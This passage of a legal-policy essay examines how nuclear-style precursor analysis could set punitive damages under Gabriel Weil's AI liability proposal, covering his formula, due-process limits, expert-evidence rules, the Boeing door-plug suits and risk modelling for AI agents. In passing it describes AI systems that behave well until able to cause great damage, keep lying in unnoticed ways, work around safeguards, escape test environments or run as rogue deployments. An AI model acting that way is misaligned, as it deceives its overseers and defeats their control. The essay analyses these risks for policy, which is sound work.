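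Precursor analysis also depends on definitions and thresholds, and its inputs often come from the same kinds of experts. Cottrell and colleagues assumed that the hardest repairs would fail between 30 and 100 percent of the time, and used 58 percent. But they wrote the number down, so a critic could replace it and recalculate. When INPO disagreed about Browns Ferry, readers could trace most of the hundredfold difference to one line of the calculation, and then to one pump and a valve that nobody had opened.

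## Which probability would a damages award need?

When the chemical tank began to overheat, the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000. Once the cooling and the relief line had failed, it was 1 in 10. If the disaster would have cost $1 billion, an award based on the first probability would be $1 million, and one based on the second would be $100 million.

Weil's proposal starts from the first kind of figure, the ex ante risk, which is the risk a reasonable person could have estimated at the time of the conduct. Precursor analysis produces the second kind. The two can still lead to the same award, because Weil's formula divides the ex ante risk among the incidents that the company should have expected. In the tank example, both safeguards fail in 1 of every 100 overheatings, so dividing the ex ante risk of 1/1,000 by 1/100 gives 1/10.

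### Weil's formula

Weil wants AI companies to expect to pay for about as much harm as they expect to cause. The formula therefore shares the punitive damages for uninsurable harm among the people who sue over smaller injuries:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Punitive damages for one plaintiff |
| N | Expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct |
| CP | The plaintiff's own compensation |
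| CT | Total compensable harm expected from the conduct |
| EP | Elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury |
| EA | The average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms |

The elasticity measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. Plaintiffs whose injuries are closely tied to the catastrophe therefore receive more.

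In the clinical trial example, Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. N is $2 billion. Each participant suffers one-hundredth of the compensable harm, and the injuries are all alike, so each receives one-hundredth of N, or $20 million, in punitive damages.

Under Weil's written rule, N depends on what the company knew, or reasonably should have known, when it trained or deployed the system. Evaluators may use the incident to choose which routes to catastrophe they study, but they should not change their probabilities because it happened. The incident would push those probabilities in both directions anyway. It suggests that the system was more dangerous than people thought, but it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because the company will probably withdraw and retrain the system.

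Weil was less strict in an April 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He said "we can update on the fact that it failed in this particular way," though not too far. He explained that the failure can reveal what the company knew or should have known. This is compatible with the written rule as long as the jury uses the incident only as evidence about the company's knowledge. If the incident reveals a danger that nobody could have discovered beforehand, the written rule excludes that danger from N.

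### When the two methods agree

Suppose an AI system causes serious incidents at a rate of r a year for T years, and each incident has a probability p of becoming a catastrophe that costs H. The company should expect rT incidents, so the expected uninsurable harm is:

N = rTpH

Suppose also that the incidents all do the same amount of compensable harm, that each leads to one lawsuit, and that precautions against any of them would reduce the uninsurable risk equally. The plaintiff in one lawsuit then has 1/(rT) of the compensable harm, and the two elasticities cancel:

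S = rTpH × 1/(rT) = pH

The result is the probability p that this incident would have become a catastrophe, multiplied by the cost, and it no longer depends on the rate or the duration. Precursor analysis estimates this conditional probability.

With two incidents a year for one year, a p of 0.001 and a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, N is $2 billion and each of the two plaintiffs receives $1 billion. (Strictly, each award should be slightly larger, pH/(1 − p), because nobody collects if an incident does become a catastrophe. Here the difference is 0.1 percent.)

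The formula also works when the incidents are not equally dangerous. Suppose the company expects one incident with a p of 0.0015 and another with a p of 0.0005. N is still $2 billion, but three-quarters of it comes from the first incident. The elasticities are therefore 0.75 and 0.25, and their average is 0.5. Under the formula, the first plaintiff receives $1.5 billion and the second receives $500 million, which is again each incident's probability times $1 trillion.

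The result depends on CT being the harm the company should have expected in advance, not the harm that happened. Suppose a developer deploys a system with a 1 in 100 chance of being badly misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer did not intend. If the system is badly misaligned, it will certainly cause an incident that does $10 million of harm and has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe. N is then 1/100 × 1/10 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion.

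If the incident happens and the jury sets CT at the $10 million of actual harm, the plaintiffs share $1 billion. But the company had only a 1 in 100 chance of paying, so its expected payment was only $10 million for a risk worth $1 billion. If the jury instead sets CT at the expected harm, 1/100 of $10 million, the award is a hundred times larger, at $100 billion. That is 1/10 of $1 trillion, the figure precursor analysis would give. The jury does not have to update N, because dividing by a small CT has the same effect.

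Weil's practical advice leads to the smaller award. Weil expects CT to be easy to estimate, since the company will withdraw a system that has failed and the jury can then add up the harm it did. The clinical trial example works the same way, because the participants share exactly N. The smaller award gives the company the right incentive only if it was certain to face such a lawsuit. An award based on the incident's own probability would serve Weil's aim better.

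The award might also be impossible to collect. Weil says in the AXRP interview that insurance policies currently tend to stop at around $10 billion. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the award passes that limit once p is above 1 percent. For human extinction, a 1 in 1 million chance of killing 8 billion people would lead to an $80 billion award if a life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use. Weil accepts that the award would be too large to pay if a near-miss had, for example, a 50 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe. So the worst near-misses would still have the problem that the proposal is meant to solve.

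### When they disagree

The table changes one assumption at a time in the example with two incidents a year. It shows how much the company should expect to pay in total.

| Change to the example | N | Total under Weil's formula | Total if each award is pH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Routes to catastrophe that give no near-miss add as much risk again | $4 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
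| Only one of the two incidents leads to a lawsuit | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| The company could not have known that p was above 0.0001 | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $2 billion |
| The company prevents one incident but leaves the danger unchanged | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| The company prevents both incidents but leaves the danger unchanged | $2 billion | $0 | $0 |

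A capable AI system might behave well until it could do great damage, and then there would be no smaller incident to sue over. An incident's score cannot include this risk, because it covers only the ways that incident could have become worse. Weil's formula includes the risk in N and charges it to whatever incidents occur, although precautions against those incidents might not reduce it. If there are no incidents, neither method leads to an award. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that punitive damages would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. The proposal depends on a high probability that each dangerous system will cause at least one warning shot before it causes a catastrophe.

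Injured people may also fail to sue, perhaps because they don't know what caused the injury or because it is too small to justify the cost. The law and economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell have argued that punitive damages should make up for this, so that if half of all incidents lead to a lawsuit, the award in each lawsuit doubles. Courts have not adopted the idea, and a jury that applied it would have to estimate another uncertain number.

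An incident that injures nobody, such as the one at Davis-Besse, produces no injured plaintiff, however close it came to disaster. Weil's formula also gives more to people who suffered more. If two incidents were equally likely to become catastrophes, and so had the same precursor score, but one did nine times as much harm, its victims would receive nine times as much.

The largest disagreement in the table comes from what the company could have known. A precursor analyst uses everything investigators have learned by the time of the calculation, including faults that nobody had noticed. Under Weil's rule, the probability is the one a reasonable company would have estimated earlier. The NRC's 2001 estimate for Davis-Besse, for example, was far below its later score, partly because the estimate left out corrosion. A jury would have to decide how close a reasonable owner would have come to the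 later score in 2001. Knowing what was found later, jurors might well think the danger was more obvious than it was.

Charging the higher figure anyway would give companies a reason to look for dangers they don't yet know about, but a claim based on fault cannot justify holding a company responsible for a risk it could not have found.

### Whose failing, and how much of the risk?

A claim based on fault also requires the jury to separate the company's failing from everything else that was wrong. The NRC's Significance Determination Process, unlike the precursor program, does this by scoring only the risk that the plant owner's failing added.

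Suppose the tank's relief line failed because the owner neglected it, and the cooling failed through nobody's fault. The precursor score for that night is 1 in 10. If the owner had maintained the relief line, it would still have had its ordinary 1 in 10 chance of failing, so the risk after the loss of the cooling would have been 1 in 100. The neglect therefore added 9 in 100, the figure a fault-based award should use.

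The same figure also works as a deterrent. For each overheating, the neglect raised the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, an increase of 9 in 1,000. The cooling fails in 1 overheating in 10, so an owner who had to pay for a 9 in 100 risk each time it failed would pay for about 9 in 1,000 per overheating on average, which matches the increase.

In this example the added risk is nearly as large as the full score, but it can be much smaller. At Davis-Besse, the damaged head accounts for only about 0.0006 of the 0.006 score if the analyst assumes that the sump and pumps were sound, but for nearly all of it if the analyst includes the debris in the sump and the flaw in the pumps.

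The jury could use ex ante risk to choose. If a reasonable owner would have found the debris and the pump flaw, the jury should treat them as present when it measures the danger of neglecting the head. If not, it should use the chance of sump and pump failure that such an owner would have expected. The Significance Determination Process does something similar when it scores one generator's failure as if the other had been out of service only as often as usual.

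Weil would prefer strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its activity causes even if it was careful. The award should then cover all the risk that deploying the system created, compared with not deploying it. A precursor score fits this rule better, although it would still include the risk from other people's mistakes.

The choice between fault and strict liability may matter less than it seems. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a company can be negligent by releasing a model that carries an unreasonable risk, even if no known precaution would have made it safer. If the release itself is the negligent act, the risk it added is the whole risk of deployment, as it would be under strict liability.

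### From the end point to the harm

The NRC's score gives only the probability of core damage, but a damages award also needs an estimate of the cost of what happens afterwards. Ayoub and colleagues use a rule of thumb that about one core-damage accident in ten leads to a large early release of radioactivity. By that rule, a score of 0.006 would mean a 0.0006 chance of such a release. The cost would still depend on the weather, the number of people nearby and how quickly they left. The FAA's method goes further by forecasting deaths.

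An analyst of an AI incident would have to continue the chain in the same way. After finding that an AI agent could have taken control of a hospital's computers, for example, the analyst would still have to estimate how many patients would have died.

The analyst would also need a range of possible costs, because N includes only harm too large to pay for. Suppose an incident, had it gotten worse, would have had a 90 percent chance of costing $5 billion and a 10 percent chance of costing $500 billion. The average cost is $54.5 billion. If the company can insure itself for $10 billion, only the $500 billion outcome counts toward N, and it adds $50 billion.

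Weil's original paper put the limit at $1 trillion. In the AXRP interview, Weil suggests that courts start with a lower limit and raise it for companies that can show they have more insurance.

The full cost of a catastrophe is worth estimating even when it far exceeds the company's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, but one catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in damage and the other $5 trillion. If strict liability only requires compensation, the developer has no reason to choose the safer release, since either catastrophe would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue for a negligence rule, because a careful company might then escape liability. Weil's punitive damages would also distinguish the two releases, since N would be $10 billion for one and $50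 billion for the other.

### What the Constitution allows

Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil expects these to be hard to prove in most AI cases and wants to remove the requirement. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic about existing law. He argues that a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it could not reduce the risk.

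Even if a state removed the requirement, the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution would limit the amount of punitive damages. The Supreme Court has allowed courts applying this limit to consider harm that did not happen. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), an oil and gas company had claimed drilling rights that it knew belonged to another firm. The actual damages were $19,000 and the punitive damages were $10 million, more than 500 times as much. A plurality of the justices found the award was not excessive, partly by comparing it with the harm the scheme could have done to the plaintiff.

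Later cases were stricter. *BMW v. Gore* (1996) required courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the plaintiff's actual or potential harm, and what penalties the law sets for similar conduct. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2007) describes *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) as adding a general presumption against punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation.

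Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation. At nine times the compensation, each of the 100 participants could receive $900,000, or $90 million in total. This is less than 5 percent of the $2 billion the formula requires.

The most serious obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007). An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, after her lawyer asked it to think about all the other smokers in the state. The Court held, 5–4, that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. It also said that the potential harm in its earlier cases meant potential harm to the plaintiff, whereas nearly all of N is risk to other people.

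Some of the Court's reasons apply less well to a catastrophe that did not happen. One was that the company could not defend itself against absent victims, for example by showing that some of them knew smoking was dangerous. A near-miss has no absent victims. Another was that the jury would have to guess how many victims there were and how badly they were hurt. A good precursor analysis would at least replace the guess with an estimate that the company could challenge. But the Court also found no authority for punishing a defendant for harming others, and a better estimate would not change that.

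A plaintiff could try to rely on potential harm to themselves. Suppose the catastrophe was human extinction, which would have killed every trial participant, and the court values a life at $10 million. If the court counts the full $10 million as potential harm, the $20 million award is only about twice the actual and potential harm combined. If it multiplies the $10 million by the 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe, the potential harm is $20,000 and the award is still more than 160 times the combined harm. The *Philip Morris* opinion does not settle which method is right. The argument is much weaker for smaller catastrophes. A loss of $1 trillion is equivalent to about 100,000 deaths, and a particular plaintiff would probably not have been among the dead.

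Risk to the public can still affect the award indirectly. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that "conduct that risks harm to many is likely more reprehensible" than conduct that risks harm to a few. A jury may take this into account, so a lawyer could use a precursor estimate to argue that the company deserved a larger punishment within the usual limits. But the jury could not multiply the estimate by the cost of the catastrophe and award the result.

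Weil thinks a statute announcing the new damages in advance might answer the Court's concern that defendants need fair notice of possible penalties. Such a statute would not obviously overcome the rule against punishing harm to strangers, which also rests on other grounds.

### Fewer warnings or less danger?

A company could reduce its expected punitive damages by making a catastrophe less likely, or by preventing the smaller incidents that lead to lawsuits. The second might be cheaper. For instance, a developer could train a model not to tell the kinds of lies that customers notice, without changing the goals that led it to lie.

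Weil describes this as a worrying failure mode and relies on the formula to limit it. If the company prevents one of two expected incidents and the danger stays the same, N is still $2 billion. The remaining plaintiff receives all of it, so the company saves nothing in punitive damages. If the court instead awarded pH for each incident and kept the old value of p, the company would save half. Starting from N has an advantage here, but the jury would have to know that the danger had not changed, and the remaining incident might not show it. If the company prevents both incidents, it pays nothing under either method.

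Companies might also suppress evidence. Ramakrishnan points out that if a developer tests for dangers and records what it finds, plaintiffs can use those records to show it knew about them. Weil's rule partly addresses this by counting what the company should have known, so deliberate ignorance is not a complete defense. But a precursor analyst needs the records themselves, and Weil's proposal could make them worth billions of dollars to plaintiffs, which would give companies a strong reason not to keep them. Liability could even encourage developers to publish models for anyone to download, which is riskier, because victims of a cyberattack may then be unable to show that the attacker used a particular model. A model that runs on the developer's own servers can leave records.

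Cristian Trout has proposed a scheme that would not depend on incidents, in which the government would require AI developers to buy indemnity against uninsurable harm and charge each one according to its risk. It would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and scoring their answers with a method designed to reward honesty. Trout argues that this would use private information better than the alternatives and show developers more clearly which risks to reduce in order to pay less.

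These are fair criticisms of punitive damages. A developer's staff may know of dangers that never come up at a trial, and a verdict imposes one large sum on the company long after it deployed the system. Trout's fees would still require a probability, but it would be the ex ante risk, estimated without an incident to start from.

Weil has answered similar objections from other critics. Weil argues that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is, and that a jury makes its estimate after a system has failed, when more is known. Weil also argues that jurors' errors matter little if they are not biased in one direction, because companies respond to the award they expect on average. This second argument holds for random errors, but not if every jury relies on models that omit the same danger.

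Weil also wants the law to require liability insurance, so that an insurer would have to judge the risk before deployment and the developer would pay for it immediately. But most insurers could not cover the largest losses. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds to fill part of the gap. Investors would put up money that they lose if a defined AI disaster happens, and each developer would pay them a return that depends on an independent rating of its safety. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 percent a year and estimate that the five largest developers could initially support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most one-twentieth of the $10 billion at which Weil says ordinary insurance tends to stop.

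## Would a US court admit such an estimate?

A federal judge would probably let a jury hear a nuclear precursor estimate if the expert gave it as a range, but would probably exclude an estimate that depends mainly on one analyst's judgment. The judge would apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers expert witnesses. State courts have their own rules, and some, including Washington's, put more weight on whether other experts accept the method.

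### What the judge has to decide

Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the side that calls an expert must persuade the judge that four things are more likely than not true: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony is based on enough facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case.

The "more likely than not" standard applies to those four conditions, not to the catastrophe. An expert may testify that an incident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe if the judge finds it more likely than not that the expert reached the figure reliably.

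Most of the tests for reliability come from three Supreme Court decisions. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Court made trial judges responsible for keeping out unreliable scientific evidence. It suggested they ask whether anyone can test the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether it has standards for its use, and whether the field accepts it.

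In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts had blamed an electrician's lung cancer on industrial chemicals, partly because infant mice developed tumors after massive doses of the chemicals. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion.

The Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to cover testimony from engineers and all other experts. A tire had blown out, and one passenger had died. An engineer examined the tire for four signs of misuse, found fewer than his own rule required to blame misuse, and concluded that the tire was defective. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony, because nothing showed that other experts in the industry used the same rule.

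These tests are flexible. The committee that drafts the rule wrote in 2000 that judges rarely reject experts and that cross-examination is the usual remedy for weak evidence. The side offering an expert has to show that the opinion is reliable, which is easier than showing it is correct. Two experts who use competing methods can both testify.

The December 2023 amendment clarified judges' duty to screen expert testimony. Many courts had let juries decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied the method properly, which the committee called a mistake. The amendment also reworded the fourth condition to stop experts from claiming more than their methods can support. A plaintiff who wins with a weak estimate can still lose on appeal. In *Sardis v. Overhead Door* (2021), an appeals court that had considered the planned amendment reversed a verdict for the plaintiff because the trial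 judge had not properly screened the experts, according to ALFA International's *The Standards for Admission of Expert Testimony Under Federal Rule of Evidence*.

### A nuclear estimate

Suppose an expert wanted to give a jury the NRC's score of 0.006 for Davis-Besse. Nobody can test that score directly, but the committee treats a method as testable if an opponent can challenge it "in some objective sense." An opponent could easily do this because the NRC published its inputs.

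The score would also do well on review and standards because the NRC has internal checks and a handbook. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, criticized the NRC in an older report for making plant owners calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards. That criticism concerned the owners' risk assessments, whereas the precursor program uses the NRC's models.

The weakest point is the lack of an established error rate. The best-known comparison would help the other side, because two teams that scored the same incidents in 1982 typically differed by a factor of about 20. The models have improved since then, but an expert would still need to explain why the jury should expect a smaller error now.

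In its 2023 note, the committee advises judges to ask for an error rate, where possible, before admitting forensic evidence such as matching marks or fingerprints. According to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, a co-chair of a White House science advisers' project had asked for standards to keep forensic witnesses from overstating their findings. A judge could reasonably ask for a reactor model's error rate too, although the committee did not have such models in mind.

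Acceptance of the score depends on how the expert uses it. Nuclear engineers accept PRA for finding weaknesses. In its policy statement on severe accidents, the NRC reported that each plant-specific assessment had exposed "relatively unique vulnerabilities." But in 1983 the agency declined to turn its safety goals into binding numerical limits, because PRA was too uncertain to show whether a plant met them. In its notes, the committee tells judges to consider whether a field reliably produces the type of opinion offered. Experts can be good at ranking incidents and still be unable to tell a jury whether the probability was 0.002 or 0.03.

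An expert could deal with much of this by giving the whole range and explaining the assumptions behind it, thereby claiming only what the method supports. The gap between data and conclusion would be larger if the expert went beyond core damage to estimate deaths and dollar losses, particularly if the only link was Ayoub and colleagues' one-in-ten rule of thumb.

The judge would also ask whether the score helps the jury decide the question at issue. In a fault-based claim, the expert would first have to recalculate the score to cover only the owner's failing.

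### An estimate without a tested model

The FAA's invented example of the burning entertainment system shows how a simpler estimate would fare in court. The 1/9 chance of a burn-through came from the fleet's record, but the 1/20 chance that a burn-through would start an uncontrolled fire was the engineer's judgment.

The committee quotes an appeals court's view that "any step that renders the analysis unreliable" makes the expert's testimony inadmissible. That is a severe test for a chain of probabilities, because one unreliable step is enough to exclude the whole estimate. If the judge rejects the 1/20 as unreliable, the estimate is inadmissible even though the 1/9 rests on good data.

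On the *Daubert* questions, the engineer could test the doubtful step by burning through some cases in a laboratory. Without such tests, the estimate would have no known error rate. The FAA's handbook gives an expert some standards to follow even without a full model, but it leaves the engineer to choose the steps in the chain, and another engineer might choose different ones.

Acceptance would be harder to argue. In *Kumho*, the Court wanted experts to be as rigorous in court as they are in their normal work, and FAA engineers do normally rely on judgment. But the National Academies criticized them for it, and a figure that is good enough for deciding whether to order a repair may be too rough for calculating a payment.

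Judges accept experience as a basis for an opinion if the expert can explain how it leads to the conclusion. A mechanic who has examined a thousand engines can do that, but nobody has seen enough near-misses of a new kind to learn how often they become disasters. The committee also advises that the more subjective and controversial an expert's method is, the more likely it is that the judge should exclude the testimony.

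A plaintiff has some ways around these problems:

- The expert could survey other specialists in a structured way, as the NRC did for the cavity at Davis-Besse. The committee counts "the reliable opinions of other experts" as data.
- The expert could testify conditionally, for example by telling the jury what the overall probability would be if 1 burn-through in 20 started a fire. Experts may rely on hypothetical facts, but other evidence has to support them.
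- The expert could explain how event trees work and which safeguards were left, without giving a number. Judges have long allowed experts to teach juries general principles.

The third option is the safest, and it could help a jury decide how badly a company behaved. But Weil's formula needs a number, and jurors who heard only the explanation would have to make one up.

### Risk assessment in licensing cases

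Courts have dealt with PRA mostly when somebody challenged a reactor's license. In 1975 a federal appeals court allowed regulators to leave severe accidents out of environmental reviews because such accidents were so unlikely. The *Reactor Safety Study* and Three Mile Island made that position hard to defend, and the NRC gave it up in 1980.

The leading later case is the Third Circuit's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), about a plant 25 miles from Philadelphia. A citizens' group argued that the NRC should have considered design changes that would limit the damage from a severe accident. The NRC's lawyers replied that the risk was too "remote and speculative" to consider. The court refused to assume this because the agency had never made such a finding and had spent $50 million studying these accidents. The judges also pointed out that an equally likely accident poses more risk near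 a large city, since risk is likelihood multiplied by consequences.

The citizens' group lost on the issue of sabotage. The NRC held that sabotage was beyond the state of the art of PRA. An expert from the Union of Concerned Scientists answered that insiders had sabotaged plants at least eleven times between 1971 and 1981, so there were data. The NRC's review boards found this insufficient, and the court deferred to them. It said the group should have proposed "some method or theory" for analyzing the risk, and declined to order a "standardless proceeding."

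This part of the decision could matter for AI because an AI agent that looks for a way around a safeguard behaves more like a saboteur than like a worn pump. A judge who wants a method for estimating the risk may not be satisfied with a count of past incidents. The court did, however, contrast the case with an earlier one about psychological stress near Three Mile Island, in which a licensing board made the NRC consider the stress, partly because responsible organizations were already trying to quantify it. If several independent groups were estimating a type of AI risk, a court would find it harder to dismiss the risk as unmeasurable.

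The Third Circuit also let the NRC leave out economic losses occurring more than a year after an accident, although the court called one year surprisingly short. The NRC had considered those later losses too uncertain to calculate, but a damages expert would have to estimate them.

In these rulings the court was reviewing a government agency, not applying Rule 702, and it gave the agency great deference on scientific questions, which a plaintiff's expert would not get. A closer precedent would be a tort, insurance or punitive damages case in which an expert estimated the probability of a disaster that did not happen. The committee's notes on Rule 702 cite more than twenty decisions, but none appears to be of this kind. Even if one exists elsewhere, a judge asked to admit such an estimate would have little precedent to follow.

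### The door-plug lawsuits

On January 5, 2024, a door-sized panel blew out of a new Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The pilots turned back and landed. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, according to aero.de's *Boeing muss keinen "Strafschadensersatz" leisten* (2026). Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the bolts that held the panel and not put them back.

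The passengers have mostly sued over what they went through, not over the crash that might have followed. Three of them asked for $1 billion. Rosenblatt reported in *With blowout probe done, lawsuits take off against Boeing, Alaska Air* that their lawyer said changing Boeing's conduct was "going to take a number on that scale," which is close to Weil's reason for punitive damages. The three later dropped their punitive damages claim and settled in July 2025 for an undisclosed sum. The airplane's captain has also sued, for $10 million. The complaint, *Fisher v. Boeing* (2026), opens with "Tragedy was avoided" and includes claims for emotional distress and defamation.

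Other passengers are still seeking punitive damages, and the parties disagree about which state's law applies. Washington allows punitive damages only where a statute provides for them. The passengers argue that Illinois law should apply because they blame decisions made at Boeing's former headquarters in Chicago (Law360, *Boeing Can't Avoid Punitives With HQ Move, Passengers Say*). In May 2026 a Washington judge postponed a ruling so the passengers could investigate management's role (Adlin 2026, *Boeing 737 Max Judge Delays Ruling On Punitive Damages*).

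Reports of what happened next differ. Law360's *Boeing Can't Preclude Punitive Damages In Door Plug Suit* reports that a judge rejected Boeing's attempt to end the claim and allowed more investigation of the Illinois question. On October 22, 2026, aero.de reported that a judge had ruled out punitive damages before a trial expected in 2027. They may be about different lawsuits.

If a court does allow punitive damages, this would be a fairly good case for a precursor estimate. Everyone on board was in danger, so the passengers could argue that a crash was a potential harm to them, not to strangers. Suppose an expert found a 1 in 100 chance that losing the panel would bring down the airplane. If a life is worth $10 million, the expected loss for each passenger would be $100,000. Boeing has long records of how its airplanes behave when they lose pressure or parts, so the expert would have more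 data than an analyst of an AI incident.

An estimate might also help with a claim that doesn't depend on punitive damages. In May 2025 a judge let nearly 40 passengers sue for "outrage," as Lamm (2025) reported in *Boeing, Alaska Air Can't Dodge Outrage Claim In Blowout Suit*. Their lawyers at Stritmatter Law say the passengers have to show that the misconduct was intentional or reckless and went beyond all bounds of decency. The probability that the missing bolts would kill people is relevant to whether leaving them out was reckless, provided that somebody at Boeing knew or should have known they were missing.

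### Who would make the estimate?

The most convincing estimate would probably come from a government agency with no stake in the lawsuit. Courts normally exclude written statements by people who don't testify, but Rule 803(8) makes an exception in civil cases for the factual findings of official investigations. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court held that these findings can include an investigator's conclusions. The other side can still keep the report out by showing that it is untrustworthy, for example because the agency was protecting its own reputation, as the NRC had reason to do after Davis-Besse.

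Congress has blocked this route for some of the best investigations. No part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report can be evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had failed to train, guide and oversee its workers adequately, but passengers who sue over the door-plug accident can't show the jury that conclusion. They can use the factual reports of the NTSB's investigators, which its regulations treat separately, and have their own experts draw conclusions from them.

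The passengers' experts may also disagree with the NTSB. Pressure warnings had come on during three earlier flights of the same airplane. The NTSB found no evidence of a link to the blowout, but two of the passengers' lawyers told Rosenblatt that they would look into the warnings. If there was a link, the airline had a warning before the panel came off. The jury might have to decide whether there was a link without learning what the NTSB had found.

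Nuclear incident reports have similar protection. The U.S. Code's *Licensee incident reports as evidence* (2021) bars the reports that plant owners must send to the NRC as evidence in any damages suit over the events they describe. It does not mention the NRC's own analysis, so a precursor score might still be admissible. An expert might also be able to use the owner's report without showing it to the jury, since Rule 703 lets experts rely on inadmissible information if others in their field reasonably would. It is uncertain whether a judge would accept this as consistent with the statute.

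A judge can also appoint an expert under Rule 706. The parties can question that expert and still call their own. Judges seldom appoint experts, but doing so would suit a precursor estimate, because neither side would be paying for a particular answer. However, jurors might trust a court's expert too much. The expert would also still need the company's records and a sound method.

Without an agency or a court-appointed expert, the jury would hear only from experts hired by each side. Judges consider whether an expert formed an opinion for the lawsuit or in independent research, but they don't exclude experts just because a party is paying them. FirstEnergy's insurance claim shows the risk of relying on the parties' experts. If two qualified experts used defensible assumptions and reached probabilities that differed tenfold, the judge could admit both, and the jury would have to choose between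 awards that also differed tenfold.

### Would companies stop reporting?

Companies that fear very large claims may write fewer incident reports or leave out the most useful details. Tamuz found that pilots' reports to aviation's confidential reporting system vary with their incentives to send them, but this evidence is indirect and doesn't show how much less a company would report to avoid a lawsuit. Pilots decide for themselves whether to send a voluntary report, whereas a company has lawyers to advise it and may need the same records to fix its product.

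Supporters of liability can reply that governments don't have to rely on goodwill, because they can require reports and punish companies that don't file them. The NRC already does this with nuclear plants. But Congress did not rely on compulsion alone, and has kept these reports out of damages suits since 1961. Mandatory reporting also misses some problems. At Waterford, only an inspection revealed a generator failure, and AI developers have no resident federal inspectors.

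The nuclear statute suggests a compromise. It excludes only the report, so plaintiffs can still establish the facts by questioning witnesses and demanding equipment records. A similar law for AI could require a prompt report, keep it out of damages suits, and require the developer to preserve its logs. Companies would still have some reason to leave things out, since a plaintiff's lawyer could use even an inadmissible report to find other evidence. But a precursor analyst could work without the report if the logs recorded which safeguards had failed and which had worked.

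## What could stand in for the plant model when the system is an AI?

Logs can show which safeguards failed in an AI incident, but an analyst also has to know how likely the remaining ones were to fail. For a reactor, the NRC gets these probabilities from its model of the plant. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI system, only fragments of one. Unlike a reactor engineer, though, an analyst can restart an AI agent partway through an incident and watch what it does, thousands of times if necessary.

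### Which parts exist

The table compares the parts of the NRC's calculation with what analysts of AI had in late 2026.

| Part | US reactors | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | Standard types, such as a loss of outside power | No standard types, but the incident itself supplies one |
| List of safeguards | An event tree for each type of upset | Different for each developer, and often confidential |
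| Failure rates | Industry-wide averages | A few measured rates of model misbehavior, and very little on other safeguards |
| End state | Core damage | Several candidates |
| Past incidents | More than 900 scored precursors | A few dozen described in public, none scored this way |

The initiating event is the easiest part to handle. If an agent has already broken out of its test environment, the analyst sets the probability of a breakout to 1, as the NRC does for a loss of power when a plant has lost power, and doesn't need to know how often agents break out.

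The safeguards might include the model's training, an isolated computer, passwords that give little access, a monitoring system and a person who approves risky actions. For cyberattacks, analysts can arrange these using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of attackers' steps. No equivalent exists for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts.

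Failure rates are the largest gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the evidence on how well AI controls work as "severely limited." Engineers can't estimate the missing rates with a fault tree either, at least for the model itself. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a power grid divides into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, whereas a neural network has no such parts.

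One candidate for the end state is a "rogue deployment," in which agents run outside their developer's control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, judged that developers' internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it hard to shut down. Like core damage, a rogue deployment comes before the harm. California's law on advanced AI offers an end state closer to the harm. It defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But $1 billion is well within what insurance can cover, so a court using Weil's formula would need a higher threshold.

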